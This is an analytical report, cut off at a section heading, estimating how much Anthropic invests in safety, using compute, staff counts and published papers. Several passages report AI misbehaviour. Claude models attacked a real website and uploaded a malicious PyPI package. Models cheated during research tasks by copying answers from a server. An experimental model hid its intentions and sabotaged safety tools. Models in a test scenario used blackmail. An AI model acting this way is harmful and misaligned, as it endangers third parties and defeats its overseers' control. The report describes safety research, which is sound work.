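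| Research's share of all compute (invented) | Safety research in the first half of 2026 | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (upper bound) | $537 million | 3.3% |
| Two thirds | $358 million | 2.2% |
| Half | $268 million | 1.6% |
| One third | $179 million | 1.1% |

These estimates assume that the July week was typical of the previous six months and that an hour of safety researchers' compute cost as much as anyone else's. The second assumption may be wrong, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and pays more for short-term capacity. July is in the third quarter, when compute cost about $9.84 billion, and 6% of that would be $590 million.

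The upper bound covers only what Anthropic counted as safety research, not salaries, mixed work or the classifiers, so total safety investment could be well above it. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, classifiers and non-capabilities research together use 8% of all compute, which would be about $720 million of Anthropic's compute bill for the half-year.

Even on a lower estimate, with research taking only a third of compute, safety research would have cost about $360 million a year at the rate of early 2026. That is more than four fifths of Anthropic's total compute spending in 2023, so its safety researchers almost certainly have far more computing power than they had then. Anthropic hasn't published their share of compute for 2023, so it is unclear whether that share has grown or shrunk.

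### Two older benchmarks

Anthropic's 6% looks small next to two well-known proposals from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI promised 20% to one safety team, and a group of prominent scientists asked for a third. Neither proposal is current, and their percentages don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It gave the team four years and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing several unnamed people, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike joined Anthropic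 soon afterwards.

OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20%. The promise covered compute "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had in July 2023, but its compute kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then, used 100 in the first year, and tripled its use in each of the next three years, for a total of 4,000. If the team was to receive 20 units spread over the four years, the promise amounted to 0.5% of all the compute OpenAI used. If it was to receive 20 units every year, the share was 2%. If half of all compute went to research, these would be 1% and 4% of research compute.

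On these assumptions, even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the Superalignment team would have received a smaller share of research compute over the four years than Anthropic reported for its July week. In the first year, though, the team would have had 5% or 20% of all of OpenAI's compute, which is much more generous. The pledge also covered only one team, and OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its existing products, whereas Anthropic's 6% is meant to cover all of its safety research.

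In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

| | Anthropic's estimate | OpenAI's promise | The scientists' proposal |
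|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | About 6% | 20% | At least 33% |
| What it covers | Safety research, without mixed work or classifiers | One team's compute | Work on safety and ethical use |
| The total | Research compute | Compute of all kinds secured by July 2023 | Research budgets, including salaries |
| Period | One week in July 2026 | Four years from July 2023 | No end date |
| Status | Anthropic's own figure | OpenAI did not deliver it, according to Fortune | A recommendation |

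Anthropic's safety spending could be closer to a third of its research budget than the 6% share of compute suggests, because the budget includes salaries and safety researchers use relatively little compute. But if safety gets 6% of research compute, it can't reach a third of the budget once compute takes more than about 71% of it, even if every researcher works on safety. For example, if compute made up 80% of the budget and pay the other 20%, safety's share would be 8.8% with one researcher in five working on safety and 24.8% with all of them.

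Bengio and colleagues would probably count some of the mixed work that Anthropic left out, because they wanted more research on making systems honest and robust, and that research often makes systems more useful too. Anthropic could therefore reach a third only by using that wider definition or by moving a good deal of compute from capabilities to safety.

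## How many people work on safety

A count of safety staff ought to capture research that consists mostly of reading and reasoning, which barely shows up in compute figures. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish such a count. It had 5,300 employees in total at the end of September 2026, but outsiders have had to count the safety staff themselves, and their counts differ widely.

### Two outside counts

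The best-known count is in Bloomberg columnist Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 18, 2026). According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Olson called the estimate rough and, according to Mentat, did not explain how the staff were counted or which jobs qualified as safety work. The 373 might include alignment researchers, people who ban fraudulent accounts, or both, though these jobs are very different.

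Mentat also lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but gives no figure for Anthropic. If the total includes those numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 170.

Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on the column, puts OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 that month, so about 4.4% of them worked on safety. It gives Anthropic about 1,500 employees, which must be too low, because the company had about 2,000 the previous September. If it grew steadily from there to 5,300, it had about 3,300 in March 2026. To match OpenAI's 4.4%, Anthropic would have needed about 147 safety staff, which would leave 23 for Google DeepMind.

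Google DeepMind probably had more than that. In that case, Anthropic had a smaller share of its staff on safety than OpenAI did, contrary to what their reputations suggest. This is weak evidence because it relies on a second-hand breakdown and an estimate of Anthropic's total, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic leads on this measure.

Anthropic compares better in a count of the whole field posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. The count included about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety at 68 organisations, and nearly 500 more in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Anthropic had 40 of the technical staff, or about 6.5%, compared with 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The British government's AI Security Institute had 50.

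The organisations in the count were found with an AI research tool, and the staff of each one was estimated after a visit to its website. For the big developers, the estimates came from research agendas and publications and included only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability.

Readers objected that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked far too small. The rule strongly favours small charities over large companies. It counts nearly everyone at an organisation devoted to safety, including some people who do other things, but leaves out an Anthropic engineer who splits the week evenly between safety and products. There may be a great many such people, and the author accepted that the numbers for the big companies could be too low for this reason. One critic thought the total measured how many people work at AI safety organisations, which leaves out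 a lot of safety work at universities and elsewhere.

One count puts OpenAI's safety staff at 15 and the other at about 200. OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired that many people in half a year, and it disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026, as Intelligibberish noted. Most of the thirteenfold gap must therefore come from a difference in definition. If the 2025 count had understated Anthropic's safety staff by the same factor, the company would have had more than 500, three times as many as Olson's total allows. So the choice of definition affects some companies' counts much more than others'.

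### Relative contribution by staff

The outside counts treat companies differently, so the relative contributions below are rough. All three assume that Anthropic had 3,300 of the four companies' 11,000 employees, or 30%. The 2025 count has no entry for xAI, so its group total of 85 leaves that company out.

| Basis | Anthropic's safety staff | Safety staff at the four companies | Relative contribution |
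|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 count of the field | 40 | 85 | 1.6 |
| Olson's total, if Anthropic had all of the remaining 170 | 170 | 373 | 1.5 |
| Olson's total, if Anthropic had half of the remaining 170 | 85 | 373 | 0.8 |

Using Olson's total, Anthropic would need 112 safety staff, about two thirds of the 170, for a relative contribution of 1. The 1.5 figure is an upper bound because it includes no safety staff from Google DeepMind. The 1.6 figure is probably too low because Anthropic was a smaller share of the group when the 2025 count came out than it was six months later.

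The total of 11,000 may also be wrong. If Olson used an outdated figure of 1,500 for Anthropic, the four companies had about 12,800 employees, and all three results rise by about a sixth, but none reaches 2. The counts are compatible with Anthropic doing anywhere from somewhat less than its proportionate share of safety work to nearly twice that share, but they don't support a claim that it is far ahead of the other companies for its size.

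The widely circulated claims that Anthropic has 265 safety researchers and spends 15% to 25% of its research budget on safety are more flattering, but too unreliable to use. Both come from a wiki that marks its staff numbers as having no published source. The figure of 265 is also more than Olson's total leaves for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

The EA Crux Project wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts worldwide spending on AI safety at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, and says that the comparison with spending on capabilities depends heavily on the definition. Even the lower estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, about $360 million a year, would be between 29% and 51% of that, excluding salaries. That is possible, but the worldwide estimate is more likely to be out of date or to leave out much of what developers spend internally.

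### Anthropic's safety teams

Anthropic divides its safety work among several teams and describes most of them publicly, but it doesn't appear to publish their sizes. The table shows what each team does and which part of its work a strict count might leave out.

| Team | Main work | Work a strict count might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Training methods, tests of honesty, oversight of unexpected behaviour | Designing Claude's persona |
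| Interpretability | Detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and tracing its causes | Basic science of how models think |
| Frontier Red Team | Measuring what models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous operation | Finding flaws in other people's software |
| Societal Impacts | Studying how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another | Improving Anthropic's products |
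| Safeguards | Screening, monitoring and enforcement against misuse | Routine control of fraud and spam |

Anthropic's own descriptions of its teams include both commercial and protective work. *Alignment* lists developing an ideal persona for the assistant among the team's tasks. *Societal Impacts* lists product improvements as one result of the research. *Frontier Red Team* describes a team that looks for evidence of emerging risks and builds defences against them, including a service that finds vulnerabilities in open-source software.

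Without dated team sizes, outsiders cannot tell whether any of these teams has grown as fast as total staff. To do so in the year to September 2026, a team of ten would have had to grow to 26 or 27 people.

Job advertisements give a hint of how many people work on safety, because most of the staff are new. At least 62% of employees, about 3,300 of 5,300, have joined since September 2025, so the jobs Anthropic advertised in that year largely determined the mix of staff it has now. Suppose one in ten of the original 2,000 worked on safety but only one in 25 of the new hires did. The safety staff would have grown from 200 to 332, while their share of the company fell from 10% to 6.3%. An outsider could detect such a fall before it appeared in any headcount by saving Anthropic's list of vacancies every month and sorting it by type of work.

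Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that in July 2026 Anthropic was hiring analysts to keep Claude from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. So at least one kind of safety work was growing. Whether it was growing as fast as sales or engineering depends on how many vacancies those departments had at the time.

### How an outsider can bound the number

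A lower estimate comes from counting the people who are named on safety papers Anthropic published in the past twelve months and who still work there. Some of them may have worked on safety for only a week, but counting only those named on two or more papers removes most of these occasional contributors. Both counts leave out people whose work never becomes a paper, such as most safeguards staff and probably the weapons analysts.

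A broader estimate comes from searching sites such as LinkedIn for current employees whose titles or descriptions mention alignment, interpretability, red-teaming, safeguards or a similar term. This method finds people who never publish, but it misses employees without a profile and those who list only a general title such as "member of technical staff", which AI companies use for all kinds of researchers and engineers. It also counts people who mention safety because the word looks good at Anthropic.

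A random sample deals with some of these problems better than a keyword search. If a researcher read 400 randomly chosen Anthropic profiles and judged that 8% belonged to people who work mainly on safety, that would suggest 424 people out of 5,300 employees. The margin of sampling error would be about 2.7 percentage points, so the true number would probably be between about 280 and 570. Reading 1,600 profiles would halve the margin. A larger sample would not correct for staff who keep off such sites, and people working on security or weapons may have good reason to.

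The definition matters more than any of this. The following table uses invented numbers for each group and adds them one at a time.

| Group added to the count | People (invented) | Running total | Share of 5,300 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities | 150 | 150 | 2.8% |
| Claude's character and training from human feedback | 60 | 210 | 4.0% |
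| Safeguards | 250 | 460 | 8.7% |
| Security | 120 | 580 | 10.9% |
| Study of social effects, and policy | 80 | 660 | 12.5% |

In this example, the company could accurately report a safety share of either 2.8% or 12.5%. In practice, the share is likely to depend most on whether safeguards and security staff are counted, since there are many of them and a company indifferent to safety would still need most of them.

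Work on Claude's character is harder to classify. Joe Carlsmith had led a team at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, that investigated how soon and how dangerously AI might transform the world. In November 2025 Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A count based on motive or background would include Carlsmith, but a count limited to work that a company indifferent to safety would not do might not, since every developer has to give its assistant some sort of character. A sensible compromise is to publish the count with and without such groups, as the table does, and to compare companies only on the same rows.

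### Who has joined and who has left

Because the counts are so poor, people have often judged Anthropic's commitment by the movements of well-known researchers. For a while these all seemed to go in its favour, including Jan Leike's move from OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) called the loss of top safety staff "a bad look" for OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a former researcher as saying that by that August nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) had left.

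When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's safety share and relative contribution both rise, but the total number of safety researchers stays the same. If the researcher leaves the field instead and OpenAI doesn't find a replacement, Anthropic's relative contribution still rises, even though Anthropic has done nothing and there is less safety research than before.

The prominent news in 2026 was mostly about people leaving Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", Intelligibberish reported. Sharma wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted by Future Humanism), and planned to study poetry. Anthropic replied that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction is fair, but it doesn't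 address the concerns in the letter.

Joe Benton, a researcher on Anthropic's safety team, left at the end of August to join the evaluators at METR. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned on September 9 over the danger that AI could cause human extinction. His resignation post set off a surge of public attention to the subject, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

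Three resignations are very weak evidence about how many people work on safety. If Anthropic had 200 safety staff, three departures in a year would be a rate of 1.5%, lower than at most employers. The real rate is surely higher, because most people leave a job without publishing a letter. Outsiders would need to know how many safety staff left, how many joined, and whether other departments lost people faster. They would also need to know how many researchers moved from safety to capabilities work within the company, which would also lower the safety share but would not be announced.

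The departures are better evidence about what working there is like. Benton had been close to the work and left for an organisation that depends on Anthropic for access, so had little to gain by exaggerating. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton did not single out Anthropic and described many former colleagues as terrified of the systems they were building. This testimony supports the view that the safety staff are sincere, but it does not include an estimate of how large the underinvestment is.

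As Anthropic grew, it may have lost a kind of safety effort that headcounts don't measure. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), and it had a safety team before it had a product. In a company like that, an engineer with no safety duties might still object to a careless release. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep this culture as it grew. Anthropic says it remains true to its original vision. If Nolan's sources are right, the share of staff working on safety could stay constant while the company as a whole became less careful.

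### When models do part of the research

A count of people also leaves out the growing share of work led by Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

The estimate uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. People and AI worked together on more than 90% of the research, and the 26% is the part that Claude led under human supervision. Claude did not do any of the measured work fully on its own. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the estimate depends partly on AI judging how much AI did. Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly, and repeated measurements with the same method would be more informative than the first one.

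Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by the middle of the year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company's October filing put the figure for September above 90%. The Next Web also describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later.

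If the 26% of research that Claude leads is all additional, and people work the same hours as before on the other 74%, then research per person rises to 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times its earlier level. A hundred safety researchers would produce what 135 produced a year earlier. The true gain could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. Either way, a company could grow faster than its safety staff and still do more safety research per employee than it used to.

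AI use skews headcount comparisons within Anthropic only if safety researchers use AI more or less than their colleagues do. There is some evidence that they use it more. KSL's report supports IT之家's reading of the disputed 12%, which is that safety gets a larger share of the compute in AI-driven research than in research overall. If so, headcount understates safety work more than it understates capabilities work. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, since a rival with a smaller safety team but better models might get more done.

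As AI agents do more of the research, the people who oversee them also have more work. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, nearly six for every employee. At the rate Anthropic reported, screening blocked over 21,000 of the agents' decisions that month. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 3,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for 22 people. Anthropic surely automates much of this review. But a safety team that grows in proportion to the human staff could still fall behind if the number of agents grows faster.

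Some of this work is already reaching researchers who used to do something else. Lindsey (2026) explained on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely, but has turned over the past year to work likely to help within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and the team has put significant effort into finding out why. The change may well be right, but it moves people from research that any developer could have used years from now to the immediate problems of Anthropic's own models, without changing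 the number of safety staff.

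## What the published research shows

Published research is the part of a company's safety investment that outsiders can judge most easily, because they can read it. It also fits the idea of a common good better than anything a company keeps private. Anthropic has published more safety papers each year since 2023, but over the same period safety appears to have become a smaller share of its publications, and it has published fewer safety papers per employee.

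### Where Anthropic publishes

Most of the work appears in the *Research* section of Anthropic's website, which groups posts by team. The alignment team's page lists 51 posts by that team, 38 by the Frontier Red Team, 35 by interpretability, 25 by societal impacts, and 72 by economics, engineering and science combined. Alignment, interpretability and red-teaming therefore make up 56% of the total. The interpretability team's page, apparently from a different date, has slightly different counts, which lower the share to 53%.

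Anthropic's alignment team set up a separate site, the *Alignment Science Blog*, for research notes and early findings that don't merit a full publication, but its 78 entries from April 2022 to July 2026 also include many full papers. The interpretability team has a similar outlet, the Transformer Circuits thread, for both long papers and short updates. Many of the full papers also go to conferences or to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.

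Some safety findings appear only in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. While assessing Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, models trained to answer questions in plain language about what is happening inside a model. The company had introduced the method on its alignment blog in December 2025. Counts of papers usually leave out system cards, so they would include the invention of this tool but not its use.

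### Three results from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any subject. Expert testers attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and found no universal jailbreak, though that doesn't prove that none exists. By Anthropic's account, later versions refused few harmless requests and added only moderately to the cost of running a model. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of how an attacker could plant a weakness in such a filter by tampering with its training data.

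In 2026, Anthropic's alignment team tested whether Claude could do alignment research by itself. They gave it ten kinds of misbehaviour to work on, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the test results to improve the method. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. They rejected methods that made the model less capable and held back some tests to see whether the improvements carried over.

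Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. They also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude, because it could test and revise more than 150 attempts in a single run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise. Anthropic preferred to treat the result as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine.

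In a second test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic also looked for cheating in about 1,600 records of Claude's research and found attempts in 39, including copying the answers from a remote server. Anthropic has published the software so that other developers can use it on their own models.

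Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examines harm that had already happened, unlike the two experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how the company searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests. An outside partner had built the test environments, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed.

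Anthropic found two recurring faults. Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that the internet was real, and it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company judged these cases more serious than similar behaviour described in its earlier system cards.

Some of these examples are better evidence of motive than others. A company with no interest in the common good would also pay for good filters. It would have less reason to publish that its own models had attacked strangers, although the story might have come out anyway once it had notified the victims. Another unflattering result came in November 2025. Anthropic had trained an experimental model on real coding tasks used to develop Claude, and the model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

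Publishing alarming results can also serve the company's political aims. In one Anthropic experiment, models placed in a fictional company resorted to blackmail. A member of the alignment team said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a legitimate reason to run an experiment, and it is consistent with sincerely believing the danger is real. But it means Anthropic chooses research topics partly for what will persuade people, as well as for what will make models safer.

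### Finke's count

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Lennart Finke tested the common belief that Anthropic devotes more of its research to safety than OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Finke collected the titles and dates of 86 posts from Anthropic's blog since 2021, 59 from OpenAI's since 2016, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

Finke gave each title to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a separate regression for each company to estimate how likely a new publication was to be about safety at each point in time. The regressions allow the trend to curve but not to jump.

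The share of Anthropic's published research devoted to safety fell sharply, a decline Finke called "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. Finke also offered a more innocent explanation for the decline, that the teams behind products such as Claude Code had begun to publish more.

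The post drew several objections when Finke shared it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Some concern the size of a company's safety share, and others concern how it changes over time.

| Objection | Effect on the level | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| The count leaves out posts that appeared only on Anthropic's alignment blog | Makes Anthropic's share too low | Makes the fall too steep, because most of the missing posts are from 2025 |
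| Companies rarely publish work that makes frontier models more capable | Makes all three shares too high | Depends on whether companies became more secretive |
| Google DeepMind publishes much science unrelated to its Gemini models | Makes its share too low | Little, unless the amount of science changed |
| A blog post counts as much as a paper | Makes companies hard to compare | Distorts the trend if a company's mix of posts and papers changed |

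The missing posts are the most serious problem for the trend. The commenter who noticed them listed fifteen, all from November 2024 or later, and twelve of these are research posts from 2025. The alignment blog had 6 entries in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 37 in 2025, so leaving it out undercounts 2025 the most.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose Anthropic's main site had 10 posts in 2023, 8 of them about safety, and 40 in 2025, 16 of them about safety. The safety share would fall from 80% to 40%. Adding the 12 missing posts would raise the 2025 share to 54% (28 ÷ 52). Adding all 37 entries from that year, even though some were already on the main site, would raise it to 69% (53 ÷ 77). The share would still fall in both cases, but by less. If the main site had only 20 posts in 2025, half of them about safety, adding all 37 entries would bring the share to 82%,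 slightly above the 2023 share.

Finke promised a second version that would include the missing blog, and published the language model's classifications so that others could check them. No corrected count seems to have appeared.

Secrecy about capabilities is a more serious objection, because a better list of posts can't fix it. One commenter argued that what matters is the share of work on frontier language models that concerns safety, and that nobody can measure it without private data, since companies seldom release research that would help a rival build a better model. If the companies have become more secretive since 2023, the safety share of their published research would have risen even if their researchers' work hadn't changed, which could explain some of the rise at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There is some evidence of greater secrecy at Google DeepMind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance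 Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that its output of papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) fell steeply between 2023 and 2024.

Safety research has probably fallen as a share of Anthropic's publications because the company publishes on more subjects than it used to. About a third of the posts on its research site now come from the economics, engineering and science teams. Recent titles include "How Canada uses Claude" and "Paving the way for agents in biology". These posts don't reduce the amount of safety research, but each one lowers its share of the total. Growing secrecy can't explain the fall, because it would have raised safety's share.

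Titles are also weak evidence of what a post contains. Another recent title, "Project Pilot: Can AI control a drone?", could describe either a robotics demonstration or a test of dangerous autonomy, which is the Frontier Red Team's job. Anyone using Finke's method would have to guess which.

The share of Anthropic's published research devoted to safety has probably fallen, though by less than Finke estimated, and mainly because the company publishes more of everything else. Finke said the exercise accurately measured something only doubtfully connected to the question of interest, which seems right.

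### Counts of safety papers

Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of the same idea. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counted research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It left out capabilities research, papers on hallucinations (confident false statements by models) and system cards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it to the end of May 2026.

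| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Alibaba had four papers, and the institute found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic published more than half of the three leading companies' papers in 2025 and 40% in early 2026. Its 2026 rate of about 19 papers a year is no higher than its 2025 rate. The compilers changed halfway through 2025, so the latest figures are slightly less comparable with the earlier ones.

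This count includes only safety papers, so it can't show what share of Anthropic's publications are about safety. The number of safety papers has grown much more slowly than the company. Anthropic published 2.3 safety papers per hundred employees in 2023, 1.1 in 2024, 1.0 in 2025 and an annualized 0.6 in early 2026, when it had roughly 3,300 employees. The real fall was probably steeper, because the staff figures for 2023 to 2025 come from late in each year, when the company was larger than its average for that year.

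Anthropic still compares well with its rivals. OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, was publishing 0.3 safety papers per hundred employees, half Anthropic's rate. Anthropic had about 30% of the combined staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI that month and 40% of their papers, so its share of papers was 1.3 times its share of staff, or 1.6 times using the higher estimate of 12,800 total staff. These ratios fall within the range that the staff counts allowed, but they rest on only 20 papers. If OpenAI had published three more, the lower ratio would have been about 1.2.

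A count of conference papers is less favourable to Anthropic. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 as safety research, of which Google DeepMind had authors on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The count starts two years before Anthropic was founded. It also leaves out blog posts and papers that were not submitted to these conferences, so it undercounts the work of a company that publishes mostly on its own websites.

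Safety papers rose from 0.3% of all papers at these conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers with no link to the safety organisations and funders that the compilers tracked. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers they could examine had such a link. Anthropic's share of the field is therefore shrinking even when its number of papers holds steady.

Citations give some idea of influence. Strauss and colleagues analysed 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, splitting the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, Anthropic had 62 papers across all subjects and Google DeepMind had 969, but Anthropic's papers averaged 131 citations each, compared with 72 for Google DeepMind's. In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic had far more citations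 than any of the universities.

Citation totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked a proper record of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters. They also objected to what companies choose to study. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where products in use are most likely to cause harm. Their example from Anthropic was Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. It covered people using the Claude app but left out businesses that build on the model, and those businesses now bring in much of Anthropic's revenue.

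### The 2024 mapping

The subjects have changed since an earlier count. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, with 31 papers, was better use of human feedback. Much of that research is the kind of mixed work that Anthropic left out of its 6% estimate. Interpretability had 19 papers, robustness 10 and tests for dangerous abilities 9.

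The companies had published just one paper on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study this behavior. They had published none on controlling models that might be working against their developers. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little commercial reason to do more research on model organisms and expected slow progress without outside funding.

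Anthropic has since done a good deal of work on both model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models, and control. At least seven entries on its alignment blog from 2025 and the first half of 2026 describe work with model organisms. One introduces AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours on which researchers can test detection methods. Other entries cover control. Both subjects remain rare elsewhere. Of the 2,328 papers in the conference count, only five were on model organisms and nine on control. Companies had little commercial reason to pursue this work, so it is better evidence of concern for the common good than any total, though the choice of subject can't show how much money went into it.

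The mapping had gaps. The compilers corrected it in September 2024 because an error in their code had excluded relevant papers. The following month Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reported that it still missed about half of that company's interpretability output from the period. It had also counted some of Anthropic's informal notes as papers because Anthropic's website called them papers. In *Circuits Updates April 2024* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team asked readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Conmy pointed out that the mapping left out Google DeepMind blog posts of similar quality.

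As Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *IAPS*, the post on which Conmy was commenting, counting papers is crude because it ignores how good they are.

### From papers back to effort

Even a perfect count of good papers would be a poor measure of how much a company spent on them, because one paper can take a week or several years. The lab-meeting notes and the search through 481 million transcripts could each count as a single publication. Anthropic's 20 safety papers from 2025 work out to two researcher-years each under the outside estimate of 40 safety researchers, and eight and a half under the estimate of 170. Both figures are believable, so the number of papers doesn't show which staff estimate is right.

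Companies also hold back some safety research, and Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. Details of a defence can help attackers defeat it, and a method that makes models safer may also improve a competitor's product. Some results could matter for national security. Sometimes researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. A company that spends heavily on securing its models might therefore publish almost nothing about it. Anthropic withheld an appendix from one of its reports on catastrophic risk. That report is about a hundred pages long, but it wouldn't count as a paper anyway.

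Anthropic's rate of safety papers did not rise in early 2026, although Claude's growing role in research should raise output per person. One possible reason is that the interpretability team has shifted towards the immediate problems of Anthropic's own models. Researchers who investigate a misbehaving model before its release may work as hard as before, but their findings are more likely to appear in a system card or go unpublished.

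## The Responsible Scaling Policy and the costs Anthropic has accepted

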